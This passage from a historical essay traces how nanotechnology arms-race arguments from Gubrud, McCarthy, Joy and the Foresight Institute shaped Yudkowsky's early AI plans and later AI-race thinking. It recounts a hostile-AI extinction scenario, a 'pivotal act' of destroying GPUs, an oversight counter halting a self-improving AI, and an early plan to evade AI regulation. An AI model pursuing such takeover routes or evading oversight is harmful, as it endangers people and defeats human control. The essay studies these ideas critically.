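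Gubrud wrote that arsenals on this scale ought to deter anyone from an adventure that might lead to their use. Yet he concluded that "deterrence will become obsolete" between rivals with nanotechnology. His argument supports only the weaker conclusion that deterrence might survive in a more frightening form and might still break down. He also called nuclear disarmament an urgent priority, though he conceded that nuclear weapons might be stabilising.

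### McCarthy and the end of trade

Gubrud thought that molecular manufacturing would also remove an economic reason for peace. If countries could make what they needed from local materials, trade would shrink, and governments would have less interest in a stable world. Wage labour would disappear at the same time. The technology would make it practical to exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space on a large scale. He considered competition for these places the issue most likely to turn even friendly democracies against one another.

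Tom McCarthy's "Molecular Nanotechnology and the World System", in circulation by March 2000, covers much of the same ground, and Yudkowsky later cited both papers when he wrote about AI. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology recommended McCarthy's essay and summarised its main points as follows. States would depend less on one another economically and would find it harder to monitor their enemies. They would also have more reason to target people than factories, presumably because a factory that copies itself is easy to replace.

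The Institute for Global Futures Research (2000) soon criticized McCarthy's essay in a mailing list reply. It objected that McCarthy wrote about what nanotechnology "will" do without overwhelming evidence, and that much of the reasoning assumed an abundance of new wealth. It asked for definitions and an account of progress so far before anyone discussed scenarios.

Gubrud's economic forecast is open to the same criticism, since he too stated flatly that local production would replace trade. His military argument is less vulnerable because it depends only on factories that copy themselves quickly and can make weapons, and a country could have those and still import other goods. In his IEET essay, Treder combined the military and economic points, arguing that advanced nanotechnology threatened both trade and nuclear deterrence.

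### A single security system

Gubrud accepted that critics could easily dismiss a ban on nanoscale parts in weapons as unverifiable. He thought inspectors could still check what mattered most, whether a state was mass-producing arms, if states let their treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory. His most urgent proposal, apart from nuclear disarmament, was a worldwide treaty against putting or testing destructive devices in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground. He wanted states to agree while they were at peace, but he noted that arms control has no natural supporters except people who fear war, and that there are few of them in peacetime.

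By Gubrud's own estimate, a buildup could take as little as a day, so inspectors who found no stockpiles could promise only about a day's warning. He admitted that states would probably abandon a weak agreement in a serious crisis. He argued that the only lasting solution was "an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime". Countries would keep their local laws but give up separate self-defence. He did not want a world government that could become a tyranny, but he did not explain how a regime strong enough to restrain the great powers would avoid becoming one.

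Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has written with Gubrud, reached a similar conclusion in his 2006 book *Military Nanotechnology*. He argued that unlimited cheap production would defeat arms control based on counting weapons, and that states should move towards an international monopoly of legitimate force. In *The nanobot will always get through* (History News Network, 2007), a historian discussing the book observed that people had made the same proposal in response to bomber aircraft and then to the atomic bomb. Writers on AI who now call for a global authority may therefore have taken the idea from any of these debates.

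### An early use of "artificial general intelligence"

Gubrud wrote that information technology alone might lead to essentially the same dilemmas, even if assemblers turned out not to work. People limit how fast a country can arm because they get tired, make mistakes and resist futile wars. A production system that ran without people could build more of itself, although probably much more slowly than assemblers could.

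The race would be slower if automated factories took six months to double. A rival that started a month late would be behind by only 1.12 to 1, and one that started a year late would be behind by 4 to 1. The period in which the leader might be tempted to strike would last about a year, which would give diplomats more time but also give the leader longer to plan an attack.

Gubrud called the machines that would replace people "artificial general intelligence". He meant AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine and planning a battle. The systems would not have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

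Gubrud thought the worst case would be for assemblers to arrive at the same time as advanced AI or after it. Like Drexler, he expected each technology to speed up the other. If assemblers came early, he thought, the world would have more time to get used to factories that copy themselves. He also discussed the "technological singularity", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's idea that machines able to improve themselves would set off progress too fast for people to follow. He was frightened that machines might escape human control, but he was more afraid of machines built for war and divided between hostile states.

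Many people credit Gubrud with the first use of the term "artificial general intelligence", but he did not popularize it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for a book they were editing, which came out in 2005. They thought "Real AI" too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later and first met him in 2010, though they worked near each other in Maryland. By this account, the match in wording is a coincidence.

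The term has since become much vaguer. Gubrud's definition is one of many that appear in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people now use the term for superhuman intelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious. Gubrud's definition avoids consciousness and is more useful for thinking about arms races, because it concerns whether a state could run its factories and armed forces without people, which no state does yet.

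### From nanotechnology to killer robots

One of Gubrud's ideas did pass from nanotechnology to AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, he recalls that he was an intern at the Federation of American Scientists in 1988, when the US Navy mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. He blamed the disaster partly on the crew's reliance on a complex automated system under time pressure. His work then included proposals for nanotechnology arms control. He saw little point in banning tiny rifles and looked instead for new abilities that the technology would bring. One of his first ideas was to ban machines from deciding whom to kill.

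Gubrud thought most people would agree to this rule, which made it a practical place to stop an arms race. He also feared that once states let machines decide when to fire, combat would become too fast and complex for anyone to control, a danger he had described in 1997 for fleets at sea and in orbit. He and Altmann publicly called for a ban on killer robots in 2004, and Altmann co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In *Stopping killer robots*, Gubrud (2014) complained that supporters of such weapons were reusing the claims that had driven the Cold War. His account documents how arguments moved from the nanotechnology debate to the campaign against autonomous weapons, but it does not show that the people now warning of a race to build AGI took their arguments from him.

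### The race that did not begin

No government has concluded that an assembler is five years away. Around 2015, Open Philanthropy found no agreed route to molecular manufacturing and no focused effort to develop it. Of the five specialists its reviewers interviewed, the two most optimistic, Drexler and Phoenix, thought development might take a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The other three, including Jones, expected it to take longer. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, whereas Gubrud had expected a serious effort to cost billions.

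Governments did spend billions on nanotechnology in the broader sense. The 2015 US budget included more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, with hardly any of it for assemblers. Drexler had already written that governments only appeared, from a distance, to have taken up his vision. Gubrud foresaw something like this in 1997. He wrote that without a compelling threat like the one that prompted the atomic bomb project, scepticism would probably prevail, and researchers would have to justify nanotechnology through immediate payoffs.

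Since no state has built an assembler, nobody has been able to test Gubrud's argument about instability. No race has begun either, which shows that warnings of a decisive lead are not enough to start one. Drexler had been giving such warnings since 1986, but governments could dismiss them as long as respected chemists said the machines would not work. By contrast, physicists had already split uranium in the laboratory when the race for the atomic bomb began.

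Governments might still get the clear signal that Gubrud had in mind. Open Philanthropy's interviewees disagreed about whether a state could run a secret Manhattan Project for molecular manufacturing. Without such a project, they thought it extremely unlikely that dangerous capabilities would surprise a close observer of the field. Bayesian Investor's *Molecular Assemblers (Advanced Nanotech)* describes the launch of Drexler's latest project, open-source software that he hopes a scattered community will use to build a public library of nanofactory parts. If it succeeds, every government will be able to copy this design-ahead work, and rival states would start out close to level.

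## Yudkowsky, 1999 to 2008: from outracing nanotechnology to safety first

Gubrud thought that only a shared security system could keep rivals with molecular manufacturing from going to war. Eliezer Yudkowsky read his paper and accepted the danger, but he wanted people to build an AI more intelligent than themselves before anybody built an assembler, and to leave the rest to the AI. He was already urging this on a mailing list in January 1999, when he was 19, and a year later he published a long plan that cited Gubrud. He then changed his mind about hurrying and explained why, so this case is documented by both a citation and his own account.

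### An argument about diamond walls

Yudkowsky began as a technology enthusiast. In *Nanotechnology*, an email from November 1996, he tried to get someone *Fortune* had interviewed interested in the Extropians, and wrote that technologies for enhancing intelligence were far more powerful than the material plenty that nanotechnology promised. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), one of a series of blog posts about his own mistakes, he recalled growing up suspicious of anyone who talked about the risks of technology. He saw them as heirs to the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines.

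Yudkowsky's confidence first weakened in 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts claimed that nanotechnology would be easy to manage. Some of them imagined unbreakable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. He added that people could not even secure computer networks, where they could observe and control every bit. By the end of the argument, he had noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive.

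This hardly changed Yudkowsky's plans. He already meant to build AI as fast as possible, and now he had what he called "a different reason" to do so. The order matters because people have little reason to look for weak points in a new argument for something they already want to do.

Messages from the time bear out his memory. In late 1998 Billy Brown, another mailing-list participant, replied to a message in which Yudkowsky gave his motive as "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". Yudkowsky thought that slowing them down would only put the technology in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a Texas company trying to build an assembler. Drexler had objected to stopping research on the same grounds in 1986. Brown doubted that there was a race to win. He thought even a specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so designers would advance in small steps and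 no group would get far ahead. Yudkowsky had also written that he would trust an AI over any human, himself included. Brown answered that he trusted no single being with unlimited power and preferred a community of near-equals who could restrain one another.

In January 1999 Yudkowsky called Drexler's active shields "a pipe dream". He conceded that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but expected military assemblers to beat them every time. He thought Gubrud's paper was the only halfway sane analysis he had seen, and he drew most of his case from it. A state could develop nanotechnology with less visible preparation than nuclear weapons need, would gain more by using it, and would be better placed to strike first. Threatened nuclear powers might therefore attack before a rival was ready. Yudkowsky thought humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI". He worried much less about whether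 the AI would be sane, and thought its sanity was mostly a matter of not doing anything stupid.

### The plan and its dates

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced that his plan was open to the public and gave 2010 as the target date. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) defines the Singularity as the creation of a mind more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky aimed for at least one such mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. He thought AI was the best way to create one, and that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race first. The plan therefore called for a seed AI, which would start out less able than people, improve its own design, and use each improvement to make the next.

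Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and no other breakthrough intervened. Drexler had told *Wired* in 1995 that he expected nanotechnology in 2015. Yudkowsky gave it an even chance of arriving by 2012 and a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because he had read of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments. He expected AI in 2020, about ten years too late, and the copying of human minds onto computers in 2040. He thought money and effort could close the gap for AI but not for mind copying. His target for AI was between 2005 and 2010.

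Yudkowsky did not expect a small team to gain ten years by itself. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software, and companies would adopt it because it could find bugs and make programming cheaper, then invest in improving it. A non-profit Singularity Institute would pay for the first prototype and the final project. He thought about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would keep it going for three years, so nearly all the acceleration had to come from an industry that did not yet exist.

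An appendix gives the reasons for the deadline, citing McCarthy's essay, Gubrud's paper and a discussion of "nanowar" on the Extropian mailing list as arguments that had convinced Yudkowsky. He expected nanotechnology to lead rapidly to nuclear war, war with nanotechnological weapons, or something worse. Organisations would race to develop military uses and then turn to blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside them tried to seize control. He also thought nanoweapons lacked the features that made nuclear war unlikely. His conclusions about an assembler race thus became the reason for an AI project.

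Yudkowsky held those conclusions more firmly than Gubrud's paper justified. Gubrud had described ways a nuclear power could still threaten retaliation, and he thought inspectors might detect a buildup. By January 2001 Yudkowsky saw no way of developing nanotechnology "that doesn't end in a short war". Yet in the plan he had admitted that he found the descent hard to picture, because nobody had set out what nanotechnology could do at each stage of its development. The case for finishing an AI by 2005 depended on his near-certainty, because it would be much weaker if the world had a fair chance of surviving nanotechnology.

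Haste also shaped the politics of the plan. Yudkowsky wanted his supporters to oppose regulation of AI and, if it passed, to evade it. If American laws became too inconvenient, the open-source project could move to Australia or even China. He hoped to reach the Singularity before it became a public issue. He argued that the engineers should decide the AI's goals, because any government, electorate or board that claimed that right would invite others to claim it too. He also warned people who wanted copied human minds to come first not to sabotage AI work, because a quarrel between the two camps would make nanowar more likely.

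The Singularity Institute began in July 2000 with this motive, and it had close ties to the nanotechnology circle. Two months earlier, the theme of the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* had been "Confronting Singularity". Peter Voss led one session, which started from the assumptions that human-level AI would probably arrive within 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident, and that it could rewrite its own goals. Foresight later reported the new institute's tax exemption and identified Yudkowsky as a Foresight Senior Associate. The institute soon dropped the open-source industry from the plan. Yudkowsky explained in an added note that a private team might be able to build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought.

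### If nanotechnology won

The plan also covers what to do if nanotechnology came first. Yudkowsky feared that it had too long a head start and that the true deadline might be nearer 2005. In that case, the priority would be to keep some people alive, probably in space stations that could support themselves indefinitely, far from the fighting. He reasoned that any surviving population would build an AI sooner or later. The stations had to be ready before armies had nanoweapons, so he argued that engineers should plan them in advance, which he called "design-ahead", Drexler's term.

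He put more hope in design-ahead for the AI itself. Programmers would write a "brute-force" seed AI too demanding for any existing computer and start it as soon as somebody made computers from molecular parts. It would make up for its lack of insight by searching far more possibilities, as IBM's Deep Blue had done when it beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky believed that Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two. The real figure was about 200 million positions, still vastly more than Kasparov could examine. Yudkowsky considered writing the AI in advance the most effective way to prepare, because it would cut the dangerous interval to the time between the first assembler and the first molecular computer.

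A year later, Yudkowsky had begun to care what kind of AI the search would find, and he treated the same possibility as a danger. In the January 2001 message, he warned that computers built with nanotechnology would have thousands or millions of times the power of a human brain, so anyone who owned one could create an AI without needing knowledge or wisdom.

Other fallbacks were more desperate. Researchers might attach nanodevices to the neurons of a living brain, hoping to produce someone clever enough to write the AI. Yudkowsky thought this would probably come too late, since machines that work safely inside a body are much harder to make than weapons that work in the open air. He also thought that even the prospect of nanotechnology might start a nuclear war, which would set civilisation back by ten to fifty years and leave the survivors facing the same race. To improve their chances,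 he suggested storing AI research somewhere likely to escape destruction, possibly in Australia.

### What the sums assume

Yudkowsky explained his method of choosing between futures with a small example. He judged an action by how good or bad each possible future would be, weighted by how likely the action made that future. In the example, Action 1 has a 30 percent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 percent chance of leading to the Singularity. For Action 2, the chances are 20 percent and 45 percent. Neither event happens in the remaining futures.

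Let S be the value of the Singularity and N the harm of nanowar, and count every other future as zero. Action 1 is then worth 0.50S − 0.30N, and action 2 is worth 0.45S − 0.20N. Action 2 is therefore better if nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. Yudkowsky put no values on the outcomes, but his first rule was never to lose permanently, and that points to action 2. His method can therefore lead to the more cautious choice.

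In the example, every Singularity is good. Suppose instead that half of the AIs people might build would be good and the rest would be as bad as nanowar. A Singularity is then worth 0.5S − 0.5N on average, and action 2 is better if nanowar is more than a fifth as bad as a good Singularity is good. If N equals S, a Singularity is worth nothing on average, so action 1's extra five points of probability have no value.

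Yudkowsky's plan could make sense even if the AI had poor odds of turning out well. If nanowar were certain without an AI, even an AI with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone would be an improvement. He projected that a world without intervention would be destroyed by nanoweapons, and concluded "I don't think we can afford to be picky" about the kind of Singularity. That conclusion also requires that a hurried AI be as likely to turn out well as a careful one. If hurrying makes a bad outcome more likely, the builders have to weigh the time they gain against the added risk.

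In 2000 Yudkowsky saw no tradeoff, because he thought almost any AI that became intelligent enough would be acceptable. He doubted that it mattered whether a mature mind had started as a baby human or a baby AI, and he expected the seed AI to improve until it could decide for itself what to do next. He left the design of its goals to the engineers, so he knew they would have to make choices, but he did not estimate how likely they were to choose badly or what would happen if they did.

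### Safety enters, and the hurry stays

The premise weakened gradually. Yudkowsky recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) that he started working full-time in 2000 on how to give an AI a morality. According to a later LessWrong summary of that post, he first allowed himself to consider the subject as a contingency plan. This let him revise his views without admitting that the old ones had been dangerous.

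By January 2001 the contingency had become a condition of survival. In his reply to a critic named John Marlow, Yudkowsky multiplied three probabilities to get humanity's chance of survival:

P(survival) = P(AI comes before nanotechnology) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build an AI makes it Friendly)

Friendly AI was his name for AI that acts to benefit people and does not harm them. His 2000 plan had in effect set the second and third factors to one, so any delay could only reduce the chance of survival. Once the third factor can vary, delay may help. For example, if Friendly AI is possible, a rushed project with an 80 percent chance of beating nanotechnology but only a 10 percent chance of getting the AI right would give humanity an 8 percent chance of survival. A slower project with a 40 percent chance of arriving in time and a 50 percent chance of getting the AI right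 would give it a 20 percent chance. Slowing down improves the chance of survival whenever it raises the chance of getting the AI right by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of arriving in time.

Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion, because he thought safety would take little extra work. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length paper that Drexler publicly praised, he predicted that even an all-out project would devote at most a tenth as many programmer-hours to Friendliness as to the rest of the AI. He thought a project would gain less by skipping this work than by having better researchers or more money, so he could ask for safety without asking anyone to slow down.

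He made an exception for the case where computers became so powerful that crude methods such as simulated evolution could produce an AI. Friendliness would then take up most of the effort, and a project that cheated on it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred. He was describing a race to the bottom on safety, and he cited no writer on nanotechnology for the idea.

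The same concern affected his advice on what to do when an AI suddenly begins to improve. He proposed a counter that would stop a self-improving program until its programmers had checked it. If the program normally made 1,000 improvements a day, it would stop trying to improve after 50,000 unchecked ones, and it would shut down if the count still reached 51,000. He wanted the checking to be quick so that a careless rival would not gain a significant advantage, and quicker still if the project's lead was short. By this reasoning, a project a month ahead could not spend six months on an inspection, whatever its programmers found.

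Yudkowsky still saw nanotechnology as a reason for haste, but he argued more carefully about the order. He now wrote that AI should come first, whichever technology was riskier in itself, because success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. Bostrom made a similar argument about the order of arrival in the following years. Yudkowsky saw a second deadline in the yearly growth of computing power, which he argued makes it easier to build an AI but no easier to make it Friendly. Each year of delay would therefore bring dangerous AI within reach of less capable people, until perhaps someone created it by accident. This deadline would have remained even if Smalley had been right that assemblers were impossible.

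### Late 2002

Yudkowsky gave up the case for haste in late 2002, by his own account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the final change in 2003, but his post is the better authority, although he wrote it six years later. A commenter on the post quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement, given at least $100 million a year. The commenter could not tell whether the message came before or after the change, but it suggests that Yudkowsky no longer saw a rapid AI project as the only thing worth doing.

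He traced the change to a better understanding of optimisation, a mind's or program's search for outcomes that score highly on some measure. He came to believe that people would be happy with only a tiny fraction of all possible designs, and that builders who did not know how to find one of these would fail. He concluded that his 1997 proposals would have killed everyone, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. He had carefully argued that the risk of a basic mistake was worth taking, but he had never really believed that the mistake could happen, because he thought that if humanity survived, the Singularity would follow and would be too intelligent to go wrong.

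Yudkowsky now resolved not to proceed until he knew it was safe. He compared his old plan to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, where good reasons for stepping would not stop the mine from exploding. He also stopped measuring himself against his rivals because, he wrote, even the best project in the world could destroy everyone. He had once claimed that a project that delayed to work on safety would lose to competitors who ignored it, but he now rejected this. He suspected that AI researchers found the claim persuasive because they could vividly imagine somebody else finishing first but could not imagine their own work killing billions of people.

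In the post, Yudkowsky attributed the failure of the deadline argument to his assumptions about AI. He did not say that nanotechnology had become less dangerous or more distant. Yet his new rule is hard to reconcile with the old deadline. If waiting meant certain death, a person standing in the minefield would have to try even a poor path, and the formula of 2001 gives the same answer. Refusing to move makes sense if there is time to learn where the mines are. By 2008 there had been time, because 2005 had passed without an assembler and nobody was close to building one. His forecast of the date was wrong, and so was his forecast of the order, since AI has come much further than molecular manufacturing.

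Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel and would co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, made a different criticism in a comment on the post. He summed up Yudkowsky's strategy as solving Friendliness first and building a powerful AI afterwards. He thought researchers who worked without a concrete design would miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that followed this strategy was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky replied that the work could not be split into two stages, because making an AI safe meant choosing a particular kind of AI and had to shape the whole design. He said he had noticed several basic problems that looked fatal, and that other researchers wanted to press on without understanding them.

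The reply defends careful work but does not answer Legg's point about who would finish first. In the 2001 formula, the factor that matters is whether *the first group* makes its AI Friendly, so one group's care changes nothing if another finishes earlier. Yudkowsky had shown that he should not rush, but he still needed a way to deal with people who would.

Yudkowsky has never said that the deadline went away, but the threat that set it changed to other people's AI. In John Horgan's interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined a well-paid project on an island, where researchers could work on AI without publishing results that brought the end of the world closer. He thought even they would work "to an unknown deadline", because no law could delay AI for long on a planet full of computers.

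### What an AI would build

Nanotechnology remained in Yudkowsky's writing as something an AI would make. As early as 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he pointed out that some laboratories would make DNA to order and others would turn it into proteins. An AI that could work out how proteins fold could design proteins that assembled themselves into useful machines, order them, and have nanotechnology once they arrived. He considered this a lower bound on what a superhuman mind could do.

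Yudkowsky was too quick to treat the folding problem as the main obstacle. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most single proteins accurately, and nanotechnology did not follow. Designing a protein that builds other machines takes much more than knowing a protein's shape. An AI that designed such proteins would still need experiments, unless it could calculate nearly everything in advance, as Drexler had once expected automated engineers to do.

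The nanotechnology debate also influenced what Yudkowsky expected an AI to do with this power. He thought a Friendly AI would probably make itself the "Sysop", the operating system of the whole solar system, and step in only when someone tried to harm someone else. He argued for a single authority because weapons had outpaced defences in the twentieth century and no shield could withstand a direct nuclear hit, the point he had made against the diamond walls. If many AIs each ruled a territory, one would eventually turn out to be an aggressor and conquer every neighbour that lacked a perfect defence. If perfect defences did exist, nobody could rescue the victims of an AI that tortured its own population. He stressed that the Sysop was a prediction, which the AI should abandon if the facts turned out otherwise. His belief that attackers beat defenders, which he had reached by arguing about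 nanotechnology, thus became an argument about rival AIs. This second documented transfer concerns races more directly than the deadline did.

In his 2022 post "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a darker role, as part of his "lower bound" for how a hostile AI could kill everyone. The AI would order proteins by email, much as in 2001, and use them to build a tiny factory. The factory would make artificial bacteria from diamond-like material, and these would multiply on sunlight and air, spread through human bodies and strike all at once. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical essay on the EA Forum, examines this scenario and draws on a consultation with Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about what mechanosynthesis experiments had achieved. Even the Ottawa group's later results are far from such machines. But the danger does not depend on this route,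 since a sufficiently capable AI could use an engineered disease instead.

Nanotechnology matters more to the remedy in the same post, which Yudkowsky called a pivotal act. This is a single step, taken with the help of a powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was releasing nanomachines to destroy every GPU, the type of processor on which developers train AI. He did not recommend this particular act, but used it to show the scale of what he thought was necessary. Self-copying machines could in principle search the whole world for computer chips without a large industry behind them, whereas a disease can kill people but cannot pick out chips.

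The pivotal act adds a step missing from Yudkowsky's answer to Legg. A careful group that finished first could stop the careless ones, so the world would no longer depend on every later group being careful too. Drexler's leading force had the same task, and both are forms of defensive monopoly. But Drexler's leader would have had to keep holding rivals back for as long as the danger lasted, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a single action that would gain time without a permanent ruler. This was also much less than he had expected of the Sysop.

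The act needs an AI that is strong enough to stop every rival and that its makers can trust while it does so. Yudkowsky argued in the same post that no weak and obviously safe AI could do the job. The careful group would therefore have to solve most of the safety problem before it could protect anyone, and before a careless group built a powerful AI. A government that learned that a foreign laboratory meant to destroy its computers would also have good reason to attack the laboratory first. Drexler had feared the same reaction from Moscow if the West tried to build assemblers in secret.

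## Safety rules under competition: the Foresight Guidelines, Bill Joy and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Yudkowsky did not cite the nanotechnology debate when he warned in 2001 of a race to the bottom on safety. By then, people around the Foresight Institute had been discussing safety rules for more than a decade, and they often worried about rivals. Most of them feared that careful developers would hold back while careless ones carried on, but they wrote much less about competition making careful developers careless.

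### Rules for machines that copy themselves

In February 1999 about a dozen people, including Drexler, Peterson and Merkle, spent a weekend in Monterey, California, drafting rules for molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute published the first public version in June 2000 as the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology.

The central rule of the Foresight Guidelines was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Engineers could make a device depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that an escaped machine would stop working. They could also broadcast the instructions to the device instead of storing them in it, so that copying would stop if the broadcast ended.

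The drafters also worried that replicators might eventually evolve, through small copying errors, until they no longer needed the vitamin. They wanted any machine that carried its own blueprint to store it in encrypted form. One wrong symbol in an ordinary blueprint might produce a slightly different machine that still worked, but in a suitably encrypted one it would turn the whole design into nonsense, and the copy would fail.

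A race to the bottom can start only if precautions put companies at a disadvantage, and these precautions were little burden to a civilian manufacturer. Drexler's later nanofactory did not need free-roaming replicators, and Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, called such factories the simplest, most efficient and safest approach. If that is right, a company in a hurry would have chosen the safe design anyway. The remaining danger was what the factories might make, including large quantities of cheap conventional weapons.

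An army would have had more reason to break the rules. A weapon that needs an artificial vitamin cannot survive on what it finds in the field, and an enemy can jam the broadcast instructions that a weapon depends on. Two hostile states would therefore be tempted to drop these precautions, each fearing that the other already had. The Foresight Guidelines left this case mostly to governments.

### How to treat those who refused

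The Guidelines were voluntary and modelled on the rules for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued in the 1970s. Privately funded laboratories submitted their experiments for review under those rules although they did not have to. But the NIH also funded much of American biology and could withhold its grants, and no institution had similar power over nanotechnology. James Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, recognised this gap. In Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), he proposed that grant-making agencies, "even military ones", require a pledge to follow the rules before they fund advanced work.

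The Foresight Guidelines called for putting governments, companies and individuals who refused to follow them at a competitive disadvantage, "if possible", by limiting their access to patents, technology and markets. The guidelines also called for developers to share the means of molecular manufacturing only with responsible parties who had accepted the rules, while leaving most finished products open to everyone. Whether or not it was intended as one, this is a remedy for a race to the bottom, because it tries to make carelessness a losing strategy.

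The remedy works only while the careful group controls something that the careless need. A small company might need Zyvex's patents, but a government with a working nanofactory would need very little. Gubrud and Treder both expected countries with this technology to stop depending on trade, so exclusion from markets would become ineffective at about the time the danger became serious.

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, suggested another incentive at a Foresight workshop session in May 2000. Developers would be required to carry insurance, and the published version proposed discounts for those who certified that they followed the rules. If compliance costs a company $5 million a year and the discount is worth $3 million, the company still saves $2 million by ignoring the rules, unless it also loses customers or patents worth more than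 that. Insurance also could not cover the worst accidents. Joy himself had cited David Forrest, an engineer in the Foresight circle, who pointed out that no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere.

The participants endorsed no treaty. They argued that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave development to the 0.01 percent who ignored it, and that countries that followed the rules would fall behind economically and militarily. They also warned that people would ignore rules they found too strict. The 0.01 percent could also ignore the voluntary guidelines the drafters preferred, but these allowed the careful majority to keep working and build defences. Merkle made this point when Foresight published the guidelines, calling for vigorous research partly "to pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes".

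### Joy's case for giving the technology up

Joy had spoken at Foresight's first conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work soon, if at all. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed by how much of its section on dangers he had forgotten. In *Wired* (2000), he argued for what he called relinquishment, giving up some lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included intelligent machines).

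Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because each could produce things that copy themselves. He thought a breakthrough that would make molecular assemblers possible was likely within 20 years. He rejected Drexler's active shield because it might malfunction and attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack its own body. He also thought that defences would come too late and be about as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He therefore saw limiting the research as the only realistic choice.

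Joy came closer than most writers on nanotechnology to describing a race without a war. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit and under competitive pressure, and nobody made money by publicising the dangers. He thought the greatest risk might be an arms race, because it would be very hard to end once begun. Habit, the economic system and a "competitive need to know" would be enough to drive it, even without an enemy like Hitler. He wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

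Joy's historical example was the Manhattan Project. Fear of a German bomb started it, but the scientists carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, since the first test was only weeks away. If he was right, removing the rival does not always stop the race. The project is weaker evidence that racers neglect safety, because its scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated the odds before the test. Joy gives those odds as three in a million.

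As evidence that relinquishment could work, Joy cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, which led to the international bans of 1972 and 1993. The United States had reasoned that these weapons would be hard to create but easy for rogue states and terrorists to copy once they existed. Jacobstein later objected, correctly, that countries had been violating the 1972 treaty on a massive scale from the start, as the Soviet Union did with a huge secret programme. But that programme gave the Soviet Union no leverage over the United States, which suggests that a country can sometimes give up a weapon safely while a rival keeps it. The United States could do so because it still had nuclear weapons, but Joy's critics expected assemblers to be too powerful for any older weapon to balance.

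Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult. In 1945 inspectors could measure radioactivity, and nuclear weapons work was fairly easy to separate from civilian business. The new technologies would need inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale and in companies that wanted to protect their trade secrets. He proposed new protections for intellectual property and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations even if it ended their careers. He did not explain how to check compliance in a country whose government refused inspections.

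### The replies to Joy

Max More, the Extropian leader, answered within weeks in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought a worldwide ban had practically no chance, because six billion people would not agree to give up such large medical, economic and military benefits. He argued that a partial ban would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to hateful and authoritarian ones. He accepted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's narrower idea of giving up only the most dangerous designs, such as machines that could copy themselves in the wild, but he expected less cautious developers to refuse even that. He concluded that open societies had to speed up.

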